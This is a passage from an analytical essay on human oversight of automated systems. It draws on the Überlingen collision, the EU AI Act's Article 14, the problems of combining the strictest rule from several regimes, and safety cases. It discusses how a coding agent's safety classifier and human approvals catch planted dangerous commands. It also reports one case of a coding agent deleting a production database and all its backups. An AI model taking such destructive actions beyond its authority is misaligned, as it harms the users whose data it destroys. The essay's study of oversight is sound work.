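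Giving the controller priority would probably have prevented this collision too. The controller had not told the Boeing to descend, so under that rule the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided, so it would have passed underneath. Either rule could have worked that night if both crews had followed it, but the crews followed different rules.

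The crews had reason to disagree because the rules contradicted each other. The Tupolev's flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow TCAS instructions. The Boeing's operator had trained its crews from American guidance that clearly put TCAS first. International procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement, which BFU considered incompatible with a system that relies on both crews complying.

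A controller and TCAS had already given conflicting instructions in Japan in January 2001, when the controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend just before its TCAS instructed it to climb. The crew kept descending, while a DC-10 was also descending because its own TCAS had told it to. The 747 dived under the DC-10 at the last moment, and the dive seriously injured nine people on board. The Japanese report on this near miss came out on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision at Überlingen.

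### An order of precedence fixed in advance

Within two months, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, asked governments to make sure that crews follow the automatic instruction even when a controller contradicts it. It made this request in *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), where ACAS is ICAO's name for this kind of system. ICAO then rewrote its procedures, and the changes applied from November 2003.

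*SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the UK CAA's version of the European rule, requires pilots to follow the automatic instruction immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, even if a controller has told them otherwise. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They tell the controller as soon as their workload allows, and the controller must then not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller becomes responsible again for keeping the affected aircraft apart only after the crew reports going back to its clearance and the controller acknowledges this.

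Under the amended ICAO procedure, warnings of a stall, windshear (a sudden change in the wind) or approaching ground take priority over TCAS. A crew facing several instructions at once can therefore follow this ranking instead of working out which instruction is best.

ICAO had good reasons to give TCAS instructions priority over the controller's. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains that a controller may not know that TCAS has issued an instruction, and so may contradict it by accident. The instructions to the two aircraft are also coordinated, so a crew that does the opposite of what TCAS instructs can fly into the other aircraft's escape route. According to FlightGlobal, TCAS also updates faster and more accurately than the controller's radar, especially when aircraft are climbing or descending quickly.

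A crew with half a minute left also has no time to debate whom to trust. The Tupolev's copilot raised the question twice and got no useful answer. If pilots learn the answer in training, they can use the time to fly the aircraft, and each crew can predict what the other will do.

This was a conflict between rules as written. "Obey the controller" and "obey TCAS" conflict only when the two give opposite instructions, just as the mine pump's rules conflict only when water and gas arrive together. ICAO ended the conflict by adding an exception to the duty to obey the controller, a change no single crew or airline could have made for everyone.

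Giving one system precedence can fail if that system is wrong or if someone ignores it. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. The version on both aircraft in 2002 could reverse its instructions if a crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. At Überlingen the conditions for a reversal never arose. The remedy included a clearer rule and a later software change that allowed reversals in more cases of this kind.

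Claude Code's settings also include an order of precedence. The classifier overrides the agent's choice, and the user can override the classifier by explicitly approving a blocked action. The exceptions are "hard denies", such as sending a company's secrets to an outside service, which the classifier is designed never to approve, even if the user asks. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

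The aviation rule gives only limited support for trusting automated checks over people in other settings. TCAS measures altitudes and closing speeds, then chooses from a short list of vertical manoeuvres. A classifier for a coding agent has to judge whether a vague request amounted to permission, and Anthropic found that its mistakes usually came from misjudging this.

### What Article 14 requires

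The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it with a button or a similar procedure. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the logging duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

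The Article does not generally require a person to approve each action. If it suits the risk, a provider could let a system act by itself while someone watches and can intervene. This avoids much of the conflict with speed. It also makes compliance harder to judge, because the test is whether a person can oversee the system effectively, which depends on the person as well as the design.

Stopping is also not always safe. Article 14 requires a procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, which is easy for a program that ranks job applicants. But an aircraft cannot halt safely in mid-air, and a program that stops halfway through moving a database can leave the data in a worse state than if the move had finished. The designer of such a system has to decide in advance what should happen when someone intervenes.

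Article 14's strictest requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as face-matching cameras. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act's introductory text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows these people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

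Two checks can catch far more errors than one if they are independent. Suppose each verifier notices 80% of false matches. Together they would notice

$$1 - 0.2^2 = 96\%.$$

If the second verifier trusts the first, the figure stays at 80%. Requiring them to verify "separately" guards against this, but two colleagues looking at the same blurred image may still make the same mistake. The second check also doubles the work. Two people who can each verify 60 matches an hour would get through 120 between them if one check were enough, but only 60 if every match needs both.

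The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This large exception may be reasonable when waiting for a second check would let a dangerous suspect disappear, but it can also remove that check where a false match may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. A narrower exception could let officers keep someone under observation after one check but require two before a step that is hard to undo.

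### Time, information, power and attention

IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that oversight depends on a person with enough AI literacy, training and authority. The people involved in the Überlingen collision were trained professionals, but each lacked something other than training.

| Person | Time before the collision | Information | Power to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
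| Controller in Zurich | Gave the first instruction 43 seconds before | Did not know what TCAS had instructed | Could direct both aircraft |
| Controller in Karlsruhe | About two minutes | Had a conflict alert on the radar | Had to go through Zurich, whose phones were off |
| Tupolev's copilot | 36 seconds | Heard the instruction to climb | Had no official role on the flight |

The controller in Zurich was short of time because of how the company ran the night shift. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The controller was covering two workstations and handling a delayed Airbus on another radio frequency. Without the controller's knowledge, maintenance had disabled the visual alert, which would have warned of the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. An audible alarm sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the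 control room heard it.

In Karlsruhe, by contrast, a controller saw the danger in time but could not act. Staff there tried to phone Zurich eleven times. Their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area, so they did not consider a general warning on the emergency frequency. An overseer who sees a problem provides little protection if they need permission from a colleague they cannot reach.

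The testers in Anthropic's study could read the dangerous command and had the power to reject it, yet 86% approved it. They weren't paying enough attention, and attention is harder to provide than a stop button. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that better systems make this worse, because people trust them more and so are less likely to notice when they fail. It criticises Article 14 for not seriously addressing such problems. The Article does require providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much, but awareness may not help much when someone has already reviewed fifty requests.

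Regulators therefore need to measure how well oversight works, not just confirm that it exists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Claude Code's old permission requests would have passed a simple checklist, since a person saw every request and could refuse it. But the planted commands showed that this strict rule had a weak effect, because the person usually caught little.

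Better information may help people as much as it helps the automated check. Anthropic improved its classifier partly by showing it whether code was going to a public or private place and whether a command would discard unsaved work. A permission request could show the same facts to a person, who would then judge a consequence instead of a line of code. In aviation, the BFU recommended sending TCAS instructions automatically to controllers so they know when to stay silent.

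### When slow review is worth the delay

The case for slow human review is strongest when harm cannot be undone. If an agent makes a bad edit to a file under version control, someone can find the mistake the next day and restore the old version. Reviewing the edit afterwards is nearly as good as reviewing it beforehand, and it doesn't delay the agent. But if the agent deletes the only copy of a database or publishes confidential records, review can prevent the harm only if it happens before the agent acts.

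A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is harmful, $c$ the chance that a reviewer catches it, $L$ the loss if nobody does, and $d$ the cost of the review and the delay. Review is worth its cost when

$$p \times c \times L > d.$$

Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is a mistake, a reviewer catches half of these mistakes, and each review costs $5. If a mistake destroys data worth $100,000, each review saves $50 on average and is worthwhile. If a backup limits the loss to $1,000, each review saves only 50 cents on average, and the company would do better to rely on the automated check and keep the backup.

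The answer also depends on the reviewer. If fatigue lowers $c$ from 50% to 5%, the first review saves only $5, which just covers its cost. Keeping human approval for a few irreversible actions therefore makes sense only if the company gives reviewers the time and information to review them properly. The formula averages losses over many cases, so a company that could not survive the loss, or that is risking people's lives, has reason to review more than the formula alone would justify.

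In Anthropic's figures, an automated check catches 89% of dangerous commands and a person catches 14%, which suggests that adding human review may give little extra protection. However, the people in that comparison were approving a stream of mostly routine requests. The figures do not show what a well-rested specialist would catch when reviewing a few deletions a day with the consequences spelled out. The automated check can also run first, so that a command must pass both the check and the specialist. A company should test its own reviewers before relying on them.

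The risk of irreversible harm does not by itself justify waiting for a person, because waiting can also cause such harm. A coding agent can nearly always wait 100 seconds before deleting a database, but at Überlingen, a crew that paused to consult the controller would have used up the time it needed to escape. Where acting wrongly and acting late can both kill, people have to decide earlier, when they set the order of precedence, test the automatic system and train the crews.

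## Is "the strictest rule on each theme" coherent?

ICAO ended the conflict between controllers and TCAS by rewriting one rule for everyone, but a company that falls under several AI laws can't rewrite any of them. As a shortcut, many advisers recommend grouping the requirements by theme and following the strictest one in each theme everywhere.

Lowenstein Sandler's *Preparing for High-Risk AI Uses, California Deadlines, and Federal Interest* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, tells companies to list their obligations in each jurisdiction and adopt "the strictest common denominator for enterprise standards." MS Law Group's *Legal Lines Around AI* advises companies to build their programme around the most demanding state laws, which it identifies as California's and Colorado's. Dataversity recommends that companies subject to both European and American law use a single framework "aligned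 to the highest bar".

### Why companies like the rule

Taking the strictest rule on each theme gives engineers one policy instead of one per jurisdiction, and an auditor can check it line by line. MS Law Group adds that a programme built to the highest standard should need few changes when another state passes a law. The approach also leaves little room for bargaining, because each theme has its own fixed standard. A product manager, for example, has no authority to weaken privacy to improve security.

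Grouping requirements by theme is also reasonable, since requirements from different sources are often much the same. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for adapting NIST's guidance to Canada, mapped 127 requirements from five jurisdictions and found that differently worded rules often served common functions such as risk assessment and transparency. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a similar project for AI in transport, merged 154 obligations from the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) into 12 controls. It reduced the risk management obligations from 53 to two. It reduced those on human oversight less, because the AI Act describes in more detail than the other two how people must be able to intervene, and the merged controls keep that detail.

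A control that merges several obligations can include everything its sources require, whereas a company that chooses only the strictest rule drops the others and assumes that they require less. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) warns against assuming that a control which satisfies one framework also satisfies another.

### What "stricter" means

If a requirement is the set of designs that it permits, one requirement is at least as strict as another when it permits nothing that the other forbids. It is stricter if it also forbids something that the other permits:

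$$R_1 \text{ is stricter than } R_2 \quad \text{when} \quad R_1 \subsetneq R_2.$$

A rule that logs must be kept for at least 180 days is stricter in this sense than one that requires at least seven days. Every design that meets the 180-day rule also meets the seven-day rule, so a company only needs to follow the first.

Compliance specialists already use a related method. Secure Controls Framework, which publishes a catalogue of security and privacy controls, has compared laws and standards as sets since 2024, following a NIST publication. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* describes the method. Such a comparison can show that two requirements only partly overlap, in which case neither is stricter, whereas a scale from lax to strict always ranks one above the other.

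### When neither rule is stricter

Suppose one state requires a lender to notify applicants before an AI system assesses them, and another requires it to give reasons after a refusal. Both are transparency rules, and MS Law Group lists both kinds of disclosure among the duties that companies increasingly face. A lender that gives only notice or only reasons obeys one rule and breaks the other. Neither rule is stricter, so the lender cannot choose between them on that basis.

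The lender can solve this by doing both, which is stricter than following either rule alone. So on each theme, a company should follow all the rules together, and "the strictest rule" is safe shorthand for this only when one rule already includes the others. An article in the National Law Review argues that American state AI laws often don't meet this condition because they "fundamentally misalign" in their definitions and disclosures, as well as differing in strictness.

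### A floor above a ceiling

It is impossible to comply with every rule when one theme sets a minimum for some quantity and another sets a lower maximum for the same quantity. For example, two hypothetical regimes might each have a traceability rule, which sets the minimum time a company must keep an AI system's logs, and a data minimisation rule, which sets the maximum.

| | Keep for at least | Delete by | Can a company comply? |
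|---|---|---|---|
| Regime A | 180 days | Day 365 | Yes, for example by deleting on day 200 |
| Regime B | 7 days | Day 30 | Yes, for example by deleting on day 20 |
| Strictest rule on each theme | 180 days | Day 30 | No |

Regime A has the stricter rule on traceability, and regime B has the stricter rule on data minimisation. A company cannot follow both, because B requires it to delete a log 150 days before A allows it to. A compliance officer who checks one theme at a time will miss this conflict, since each theme on its own has a clear strictest rule.

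With any number of regimes, let regime $i$ set a floor $a_i$ and a ceiling $b_i$. A single retention period can satisfy all of them if and only if

$$\max_i a_i \le \min_i b_i.$$

If regime B allowed logs to be kept for 200 days instead of 30, any period from 180 to 200 days would satisfy both regimes. For a single quantity like this, the company only has to compare each minimum with each maximum. Three rules can be compatible in pairs but not together only when designs differ in more than one way.

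The result also depends on how the company draws up its themes. If "log retention" is a single theme, the company can easily see that regime A permits 180 to 365 days, regime B permits 7 to 30, and no period satisfies both. Neither regime is stricter. The conflict is hard to see only when the company puts the minimum and the maximum under separate themes, often with a different team responsible for each.

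The shortcut does not cause every such failure. If one log falls under both regimes, no company could comply, however it combined them. More generally, if each theme has a strictest rule, meeting all the strictest rules is the same as meeting every rule from every source. The strictest rules are therefore impossible to meet together only when no single design could comply with all the sources.

But a company does not always need a single design. If regime A covers only its customers in one country and regime B only those in another, it can keep two logs and delete them on different days. The two laws are then compatible, and a conflict arises only if the company chooses to have one worldwide standard. If regime B is a voluntary code, the conflict likewise arises only if the company chooses to follow it. Real retention laws can also be more flexible than these two. The AI Act's six-month minimum,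 for example, applies only where other law does not provide otherwise.

### Strict wording and weak results

Even when one rule is clearly stricter and a company can obey it, the result may be less safe. Let $v(d)$ be how safe a design $d$ is, and suppose that $R_1$ is stricter than $R_2$. Then

$$\max_{d \in R_1} v(d) \le \max_{d \in R_2} v(d) \quad \text{and} \quad \min_{d \in R_1} v(d) \ge \min_{d \in R_2} v(d).$$

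A stricter rule only removes designs, so it can't make the safest permitted design any safer. It may, however, rule out the least safe one. Strictness therefore protects people from a careless or self-interested company, but it may stop a careful one from using the safest design.

Suppose one rule requires a person to approve every action of a coding agent, and a second, less strict rule requires approval by either a person or an automated check. A company that wants to comply cheaply will have a tired employee click "approve" under the first rule and install the automated check under the second. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people stopped 14% of the dangerous ones and the automated check stopped 89%. The first rule allows the company to use both but doesn't require it.

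This problem mostly disappears when a rule specifies a result instead of a procedure. If one rule required a company to stop at least 50% of planted commands and another required at least 80%, the second would be stricter in both wording and effect. However, results are harder to write into law because somebody has to define and run a test.

### The ideal point

Researchers in other fields have studied the general problem of choosing the best on each of several aims separately. In optimisation, the aims are objectives $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and $X$ is the set of available designs. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on software that helps people choose between conflicting objectives, gives the standard definition of the ideal point. Its coordinates are the best values that each objective can reach alone:

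$$z_i^I = \max_{x \in X} z_i(x).$$

When objectives conflict, no design achieves the best value on all of them at once. Boenisch and colleagues tested four networks. The most private had a noise level of 3, and the most robust had an attack success rate of 27.5%. The ideal point combines these two figures, but none of the four networks has both.

A company that applies the strictest rule on each theme may not have to reach the ideal point, because laws usually require less than the best achievable. *ParetoChat* also defines the nadir point, which takes the worst value of each objective among the designs on the trade-off frontier. For these networks, that means no noise and an attack success rate of 40.9%. Every design on the frontier complies if each requirement is at least as lax as the nadir, but none does if the requirements are as strict as the ideal point. Most real requirements probably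 fall between these points, so the company has to check whether any design meets them all.

### Deciding issue by issue

The logging example also resembles a problem in group decisions called the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates it with three employees who own a company together and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

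| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee's answers are consistent, but the group's are inconsistent because a majority accepts each of the three reasons for buying the device, yet everyone votes against buying it. Similarly, logging regimes A and B are each consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when someone combines part of A with part of B.

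List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. It affects every procedure that accepts any combination of individually consistent views, gives every member equal weight, and decides every issue in the same way from the members' opinions on that issue alone. No such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments will be complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.

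The theorem does not strictly apply to the strictest-rule method, which treats a demand and its denial differently. One source is enough to impose a demand, but all of them must agree before the company can drop it. The logging example shows that this method can fail. The theorem is useful because it shows that an obvious replacement, following whatever most sources say on each theme, can also produce an inconsistent policy.

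### When one requirement has already slipped

If a company can't meet the strictest rule on one theme, keeping the strictest rule on all the others may not be the best way to stay close to the original standard. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that this kind of reasoning can fail, a result known as the general theory of second best.

Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, explains that the result concerns optimisation in general and not just economics. Let $F$ measure the value of an option with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and let the equation $G = 0$ describe which combinations are possible. At the best option, every feature $i$ satisfies

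$$\frac{F_i}{F_n} = \frac{G_i}{G_n},$$

where $F_i$ and $G_i$ are the rates at which $F$ and $G$ change as feature $i$ increases. The left side is the rate at which one would be willing to exchange feature $i$ for feature $n$, and the right side is the rate at which the constraint allows it. Now suppose something prevents this equality for one pair of features. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that the best remaining option will generally break the equality for the other pairs as well, even where the company could still achieve it.

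This can happen with approval and logging. Suppose that a longer log would let a company trace and repair half of the harmful actions that get past its reviewers. If the reviewers stop 90 out of 100 harmful actions, the company can trace and repair five of the remaining 10. If they stop only 14, it can trace and repair 43 of the remaining 86, more than eight times as many. A company with excellent reviewers might sensibly delete its logs early to protect privacy, but if its review became weak, keeping the strictest deletion rule could make the whole system worse.

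The theorem has an important exception. Wiens reports that the original conditions still hold for the other pairs if both the value and the constraint are separable, which roughly means that the features do not interact. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that the result is about ratios between features. It does not prove that the best achievable option has none of the ideal's features. If the total value is just a sum,

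$$V = V_1(X_1) + \dots + V_n(X_n),$$

and more of each good is always better, then in Schwarz's view it remains plausible that the best achievable option is the one closest to the ideal. Even so, a company might have to accept less of one good to get more of another. The theory of second best is therefore a reason to check whether themes interact, and not an argument against strict standards as such.

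### Where the rule works: incident reports

Taking the strictest rule on each theme works well when each theme concerns a separate quantity, all the sources' rules move that quantity in the same direction, and changing it has little effect on the other themes. Deadlines for reporting incidents are a good example. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws by the think tank AEI, lists incident reporting among the subjects that all three cover.

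California's SB 53 gives developers of the most capable models 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. New York's RAISE Act will require a report "within seventy-two hours" from 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A company that reports to both states within 72 hours of discovering an incident also meets California's deadline. It has a strong reason to do so, because New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

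Even here, a company can go wrong by treating 72 hours as the strictest deadline. The text of SB 53 in AGORA gives a developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A correct internal policy would therefore be 24 hours in such emergencies and 72 hours otherwise. The company also has to report to each state separately, and it should check when each deadline starts running, because three days from confirming an incident can fall later than 15 days from first discovering it.

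Letting developers report an incident first and explain it later removes most of the conflict between speed and accuracy. After three days, a developer may know that a model helped cause an injury but not how. If the law required a full explanation in a single report, a shorter deadline would mean more guesses. SB 53 initially requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer can file an amended report when it learns more.

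A short deadline can still delay the repair, because the people who understand an incident well enough to describe it are often the ones trying to contain it. It will also produce more reports of events that turn out not to qualify. These errors do limited damage because both states exempt the reports from their public records laws, so a mistaken early report misleads officials rather than the public. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith also gives some protection to an honest first guess.

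SB 53 allows an amended report but does not require one, so an early mistake could stay on file and affect the anonymised summaries that the Office of Emergency Services must publish each year from 2027. A company can avoid this by voluntarily sending a corrected account by day 15, after a short alert within 72 hours. States that want both speed and accuracy could make the second report compulsory.

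### Adopting one regime whole

A company can avoid an inconsistent mixture by following all of a single regime, provided that regime is itself consistent. List and Pettit discuss a similar solution for groups, in which one person's judgments settle every issue and the other members lose their say. A company that does this ignores its other sources of rules, which is fine if they are voluntary standards but illegal if they are binding laws.

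Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule if its standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, but breaking that rule also violates California's law. The phrase "substantially equivalent" is useful because rules often can't be ranked exactly by strictness. For example, a federal rule with a ten-day deadline and no 24-hour alert would be stricter than California's on the deadline but laxer on the alert, so officials would have to decide whether it was close enough.

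Where the laws do not offer such a choice, a company can still follow a different regime in full in each place. For the two logging regimes, this means keeping two logs. MS Law Group warns against managing "fragmented compliance workflows". Separate policies are a real burden, particularly if the company can't easily tell which customers belong to which regime, but two workable policies are still better than a single one that nobody can follow.

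### Ranking the themes

A company could instead rank its themes and settle each one before considering the next. *ParetoChat* lists this method, called lexicographic optimisation, among the standard ones. If traceability comes first in the logging example, the company keeps logs for 180 days and then deletes them immediately. If data minimisation comes first, it keeps them only until day 30. Either policy is workable, but each complies with only one of the two regimes.

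A fixed ranking suits emergencies such as the one at Überlingen. For most design decisions it is too crude, because even the smallest gain on the first theme outweighs any loss on the second. If Boenisch and colleagues' networks had to be as robust as possible before privacy counted at all, a developer would have to give up all of the privacy protection to lower the attack success rate from 36.3% to 27.5%.

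People also disagree about the order. List and Pettit's corresponding strategy is to decide some questions first and derive the rest from them, but they note that nothing independently identifies which questions should come first. A privacy officer and a security officer could produce sensible rankings that lead to opposite designs.

### Binding minimums and weighing the rest

A more flexible method treats some requirements as binding limits and makes trade-offs only among the designs that meet them. Its mathematical form is the epsilon-constraint method, which *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) applies to the design of physical structures. One chooses a single objective $f_i$ to minimise and sets a limit on each of the others:

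$$\min_{x \in X} f_i(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_j(x) \le \varepsilon_j \text{ for all } j \ne i.$$

A developer choosing among the four networks could require a noise level of at least 2 and then pick the most robust network that qualifies. That network has a noise level of 2 and an attack success rate of 36.3%.

The alternative is to add up weighted scores instead of setting limits, but the result can be very sensitive to the weights. The developer would have to decide how many percentage points of attack success it would accept in return for one more unit of noise. The ordinary network scores best if that figure is below 4.4, and the network with a noise level of 3 scores best if it is above 4.6. The compromise between them scores best only within that narrow range, and few people could defend such a precise value. A minimum noise level is easier to explain and to audit.

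Binding limits can be so strict that no design meets them all, or so loose that they have no effect. For example, no design can meet both a floor of 180 days and a ceiling of 30. The method exposes this conflict but cannot resolve it. It works best if a company treats only the requirements it has no power to waive as binding limits. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* suggests a similar arrangement, with the AI Act as the "binding floor" and the ISO standard and NIST's framework as ways to organise the work. A company that also made its own policies and every voluntary code binding would create many conflicts that no law imposes.

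### Applying the rule by default

The last fix is to start with the strictest rule and allow recorded exceptions. MS Law Group recommends something close to this, since it expects a company to add limited adjustments for particular states.

Economists have argued over a similar idea. Yew-Kwang Ng held that when neither the ideal nor the second-best policy is achievable, following the ideal's rules one at a time is the best policy under quite general conditions. Richard Lipsey, one of the two economists behind the original theorem, disputes this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), arguing that the effect of any one policy change depends on its context. Both positions have some merit for AI requirements. A company with 150 obligations can't study every interaction between them, so it needs a default. But some interactions, such as the one between traceability and data minimisation,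 are well known, and it would be careless to apply the default there without checking.

This seems the best general repair, provided that the company combines it with binding minimums and runs a few checks before relying on the default. Under each theme, it should confirm that the chosen rule includes everything the others require, and combine the rules if it doesn't. It should then list the quantities that appear under more than one theme, such as retention time, response time or the amount of detail published, and compare the floors with the ceilings. For procedures such as human approval, it should test whether the strict version works better in practice. Lowenstein Sandler's guide gives legal teams related advice, which is to test their policies against what the system can actually do.

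A safety case can then justify each exception. The main danger is that exceptions become so routine that the company rarely applies its strict policy. Counting the exceptions helps guard against this. If most of them involve the same two themes, the company should write one rule for both, such as a single retention rule that sets a minimum and maximum period and makes one person responsible for it.

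## How a safety case can decide between conflicting requirements

A company that makes an exception to its strictest rule has to convince others that the result is still acceptable. In many dangerous industries, companies do this with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a widely cited British defence standard whose test is whether a system is "acceptably safe", and the word "acceptably" leaves room for trade-offs.

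### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "staff can restore any record that the agent deletes". Evidence consists of facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Authors usually split a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each one directly.

Suppose a company lets a coding agent delete records from a live database. It claims that a mistaken deletion cannot cause lasting loss, because staff can restore the data. Its evidence is a test in which they restored last night's backup. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates what a test measured from the useful claim drawn from it. This test measured one successful restoration, so the company needs further reasons to conclude that staff can recover from any mistake the agent makes.

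Bloomfield and Rushby also have authors record each doubt, or "defeater", next to the part of the case it threatens. An obvious doubt here is that the agent might delete the backups too. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, quotes the founder of PocketOS, who reported in April 2026 that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in a single request. The company in the example could answer this doubt by keeping its backups where the agent has no access. In a finished case, the authors have either refuted each doubt or accepted it as a remaining risk. They can keep refuted doubts on file so that a reviewer who has the same doubt can find the answer.

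### Where the practice came from

Habli and colleagues date the first safety cases to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted them in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Stroud traces the original concept to Lord Cullen's report on the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which killed 167 people. The two accounts are compatible if the nuclear industry had the idea first and Cullen's report spread it. Railways also adopted safety cases. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017, Britain began requiring something very similar from owners of higher-risk residential buildings.

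Safety cases belong to a style of regulation that sets goals. Until the 1970s, British workplace law consisted mostly of detailed rules that lawmakers had added after accidents. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set general goals and let companies decide how to meet them, so companies had to explain why their methods were good enough. This suits conflicting requirements because a company can defend a compromise that lawmakers did not foresee, but it also makes a bad compromise easier to excuse.

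There is little firm evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, acknowledge this criticism and say that industries adopt them because the approach looks sensible.

### What a single top claim leaves out

Suppose an AI provider writes a safety case with a single top claim, "the system is safe", where "safe" means that nobody can use the model for serious crime. Keeping every prompt for ten years would strengthen the case, because investigators could find more attacks. It would also leave the patients and clients whose details appear in those prompts much more exposed, but no claim in the case would become weaker. Redacting everything the provider publishes about its safeguards would strengthen the case too, because attackers would learn less, and no claim would reflect the public's loss of information.

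Someone can write a safety case honestly and still leave readers unaware of what the design gave up. Stretching the word "safe" to include privacy and openness does not help much, because readers then cannot tell which requirement suffered. It is better to make a separate claim for each requirement, under a top claim that the system is acceptable overall. A reviewer can then see, for example, that a design strengthens the claim about misuse but weakens the one about privacy.

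### Cases that include the trade-offs

Habli and colleagues at the University of York propose the BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The people writing a safety case balance safety against values such as privacy and fairness, integrate the ethical arguments with the technical ones, and ground both in established safety practice. The case begins with an argument that using the system is ethically acceptable. Arguments about the safety of the whole system in its setting support this, and arguments about the AI models inside the system come below those.

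One of their examples shows how the levels connect, with a clinical hazard becoming a technical requirement. Developers had trained a system to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The first version recommended large changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The developers then penalised such changes in training and adjusted the system's inputs, and the figure fell to 8%. To judge the trade-off, a reviewer would also need to know whether the revised version treats sepsis as well as the first one, but the example includes no figure for this.

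For the ethical argument, the York group uses a template from Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. They illustrate it with an imaginary robo-taxi service in a city centre. The authors of a case draw up three tables, which list who benefits, who bears the remaining risks and whose autonomy the system restricts. They then compare the tables and check three things:

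- No group bears risk without receiving any benefit.
- Any group that bears risk for a minimal benefit receives compensation.
- The system does not unduly restrict anyone's autonomy.

If the robo-taxis endanger pedestrians who gain nothing from them, or take work from taxi drivers, the operator has to change the service or offer something in return. If it cannot, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that deploying the system would be unacceptable. They also check that the service does not entrench existing inequalities, for instance by being unusable for disabled people.

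The affected groups, or people they trust to represent them, then discuss the remaining trade-offs with specialists. They repeatedly compare their intuitions about the case with general principles and with facts about technology, cost and law, and propose adjustments until everyone can endorse the result. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. The agreement can be conditional. In the robo-taxi example, it might require the council to publish air-quality data and reconsider the service if air quality falls below an agreed standard.

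An arrangement passes if nobody could reasonably reject it, so a rich company can't veto a fair arrangement just because another would earn it more. However, the discussion succeeds only if nobody has to make "unpalatable compromises", which may be impossible when requirements genuinely conflict. Porter and colleagues give good guidance on who should take part and what they should consider, but much less on how to choose if participants still disagree.

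### ALARP and gross disproportion

British safety law has a more definite test for trade-offs between risk and cost. Companies must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing each risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the regulator recognises a practice as good enough, the company must base its argument on it. A new technology may have no such practice, in which case the company must argue from first principles.

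Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, in *Interpreting ALARP*, express the test as a formula. In a slightly rearranged form, with risk and cost in the same units, a design with risk $R$ and cost $C$ fails the test if there is an alternative with a lower risk $R'$ and a cost $C'$ for which

$$C' - C < g\,(R - R').$$

Here $g$ is the disproportion factor, a number above 1 that sets how far cost must exceed benefit before a company may stop.

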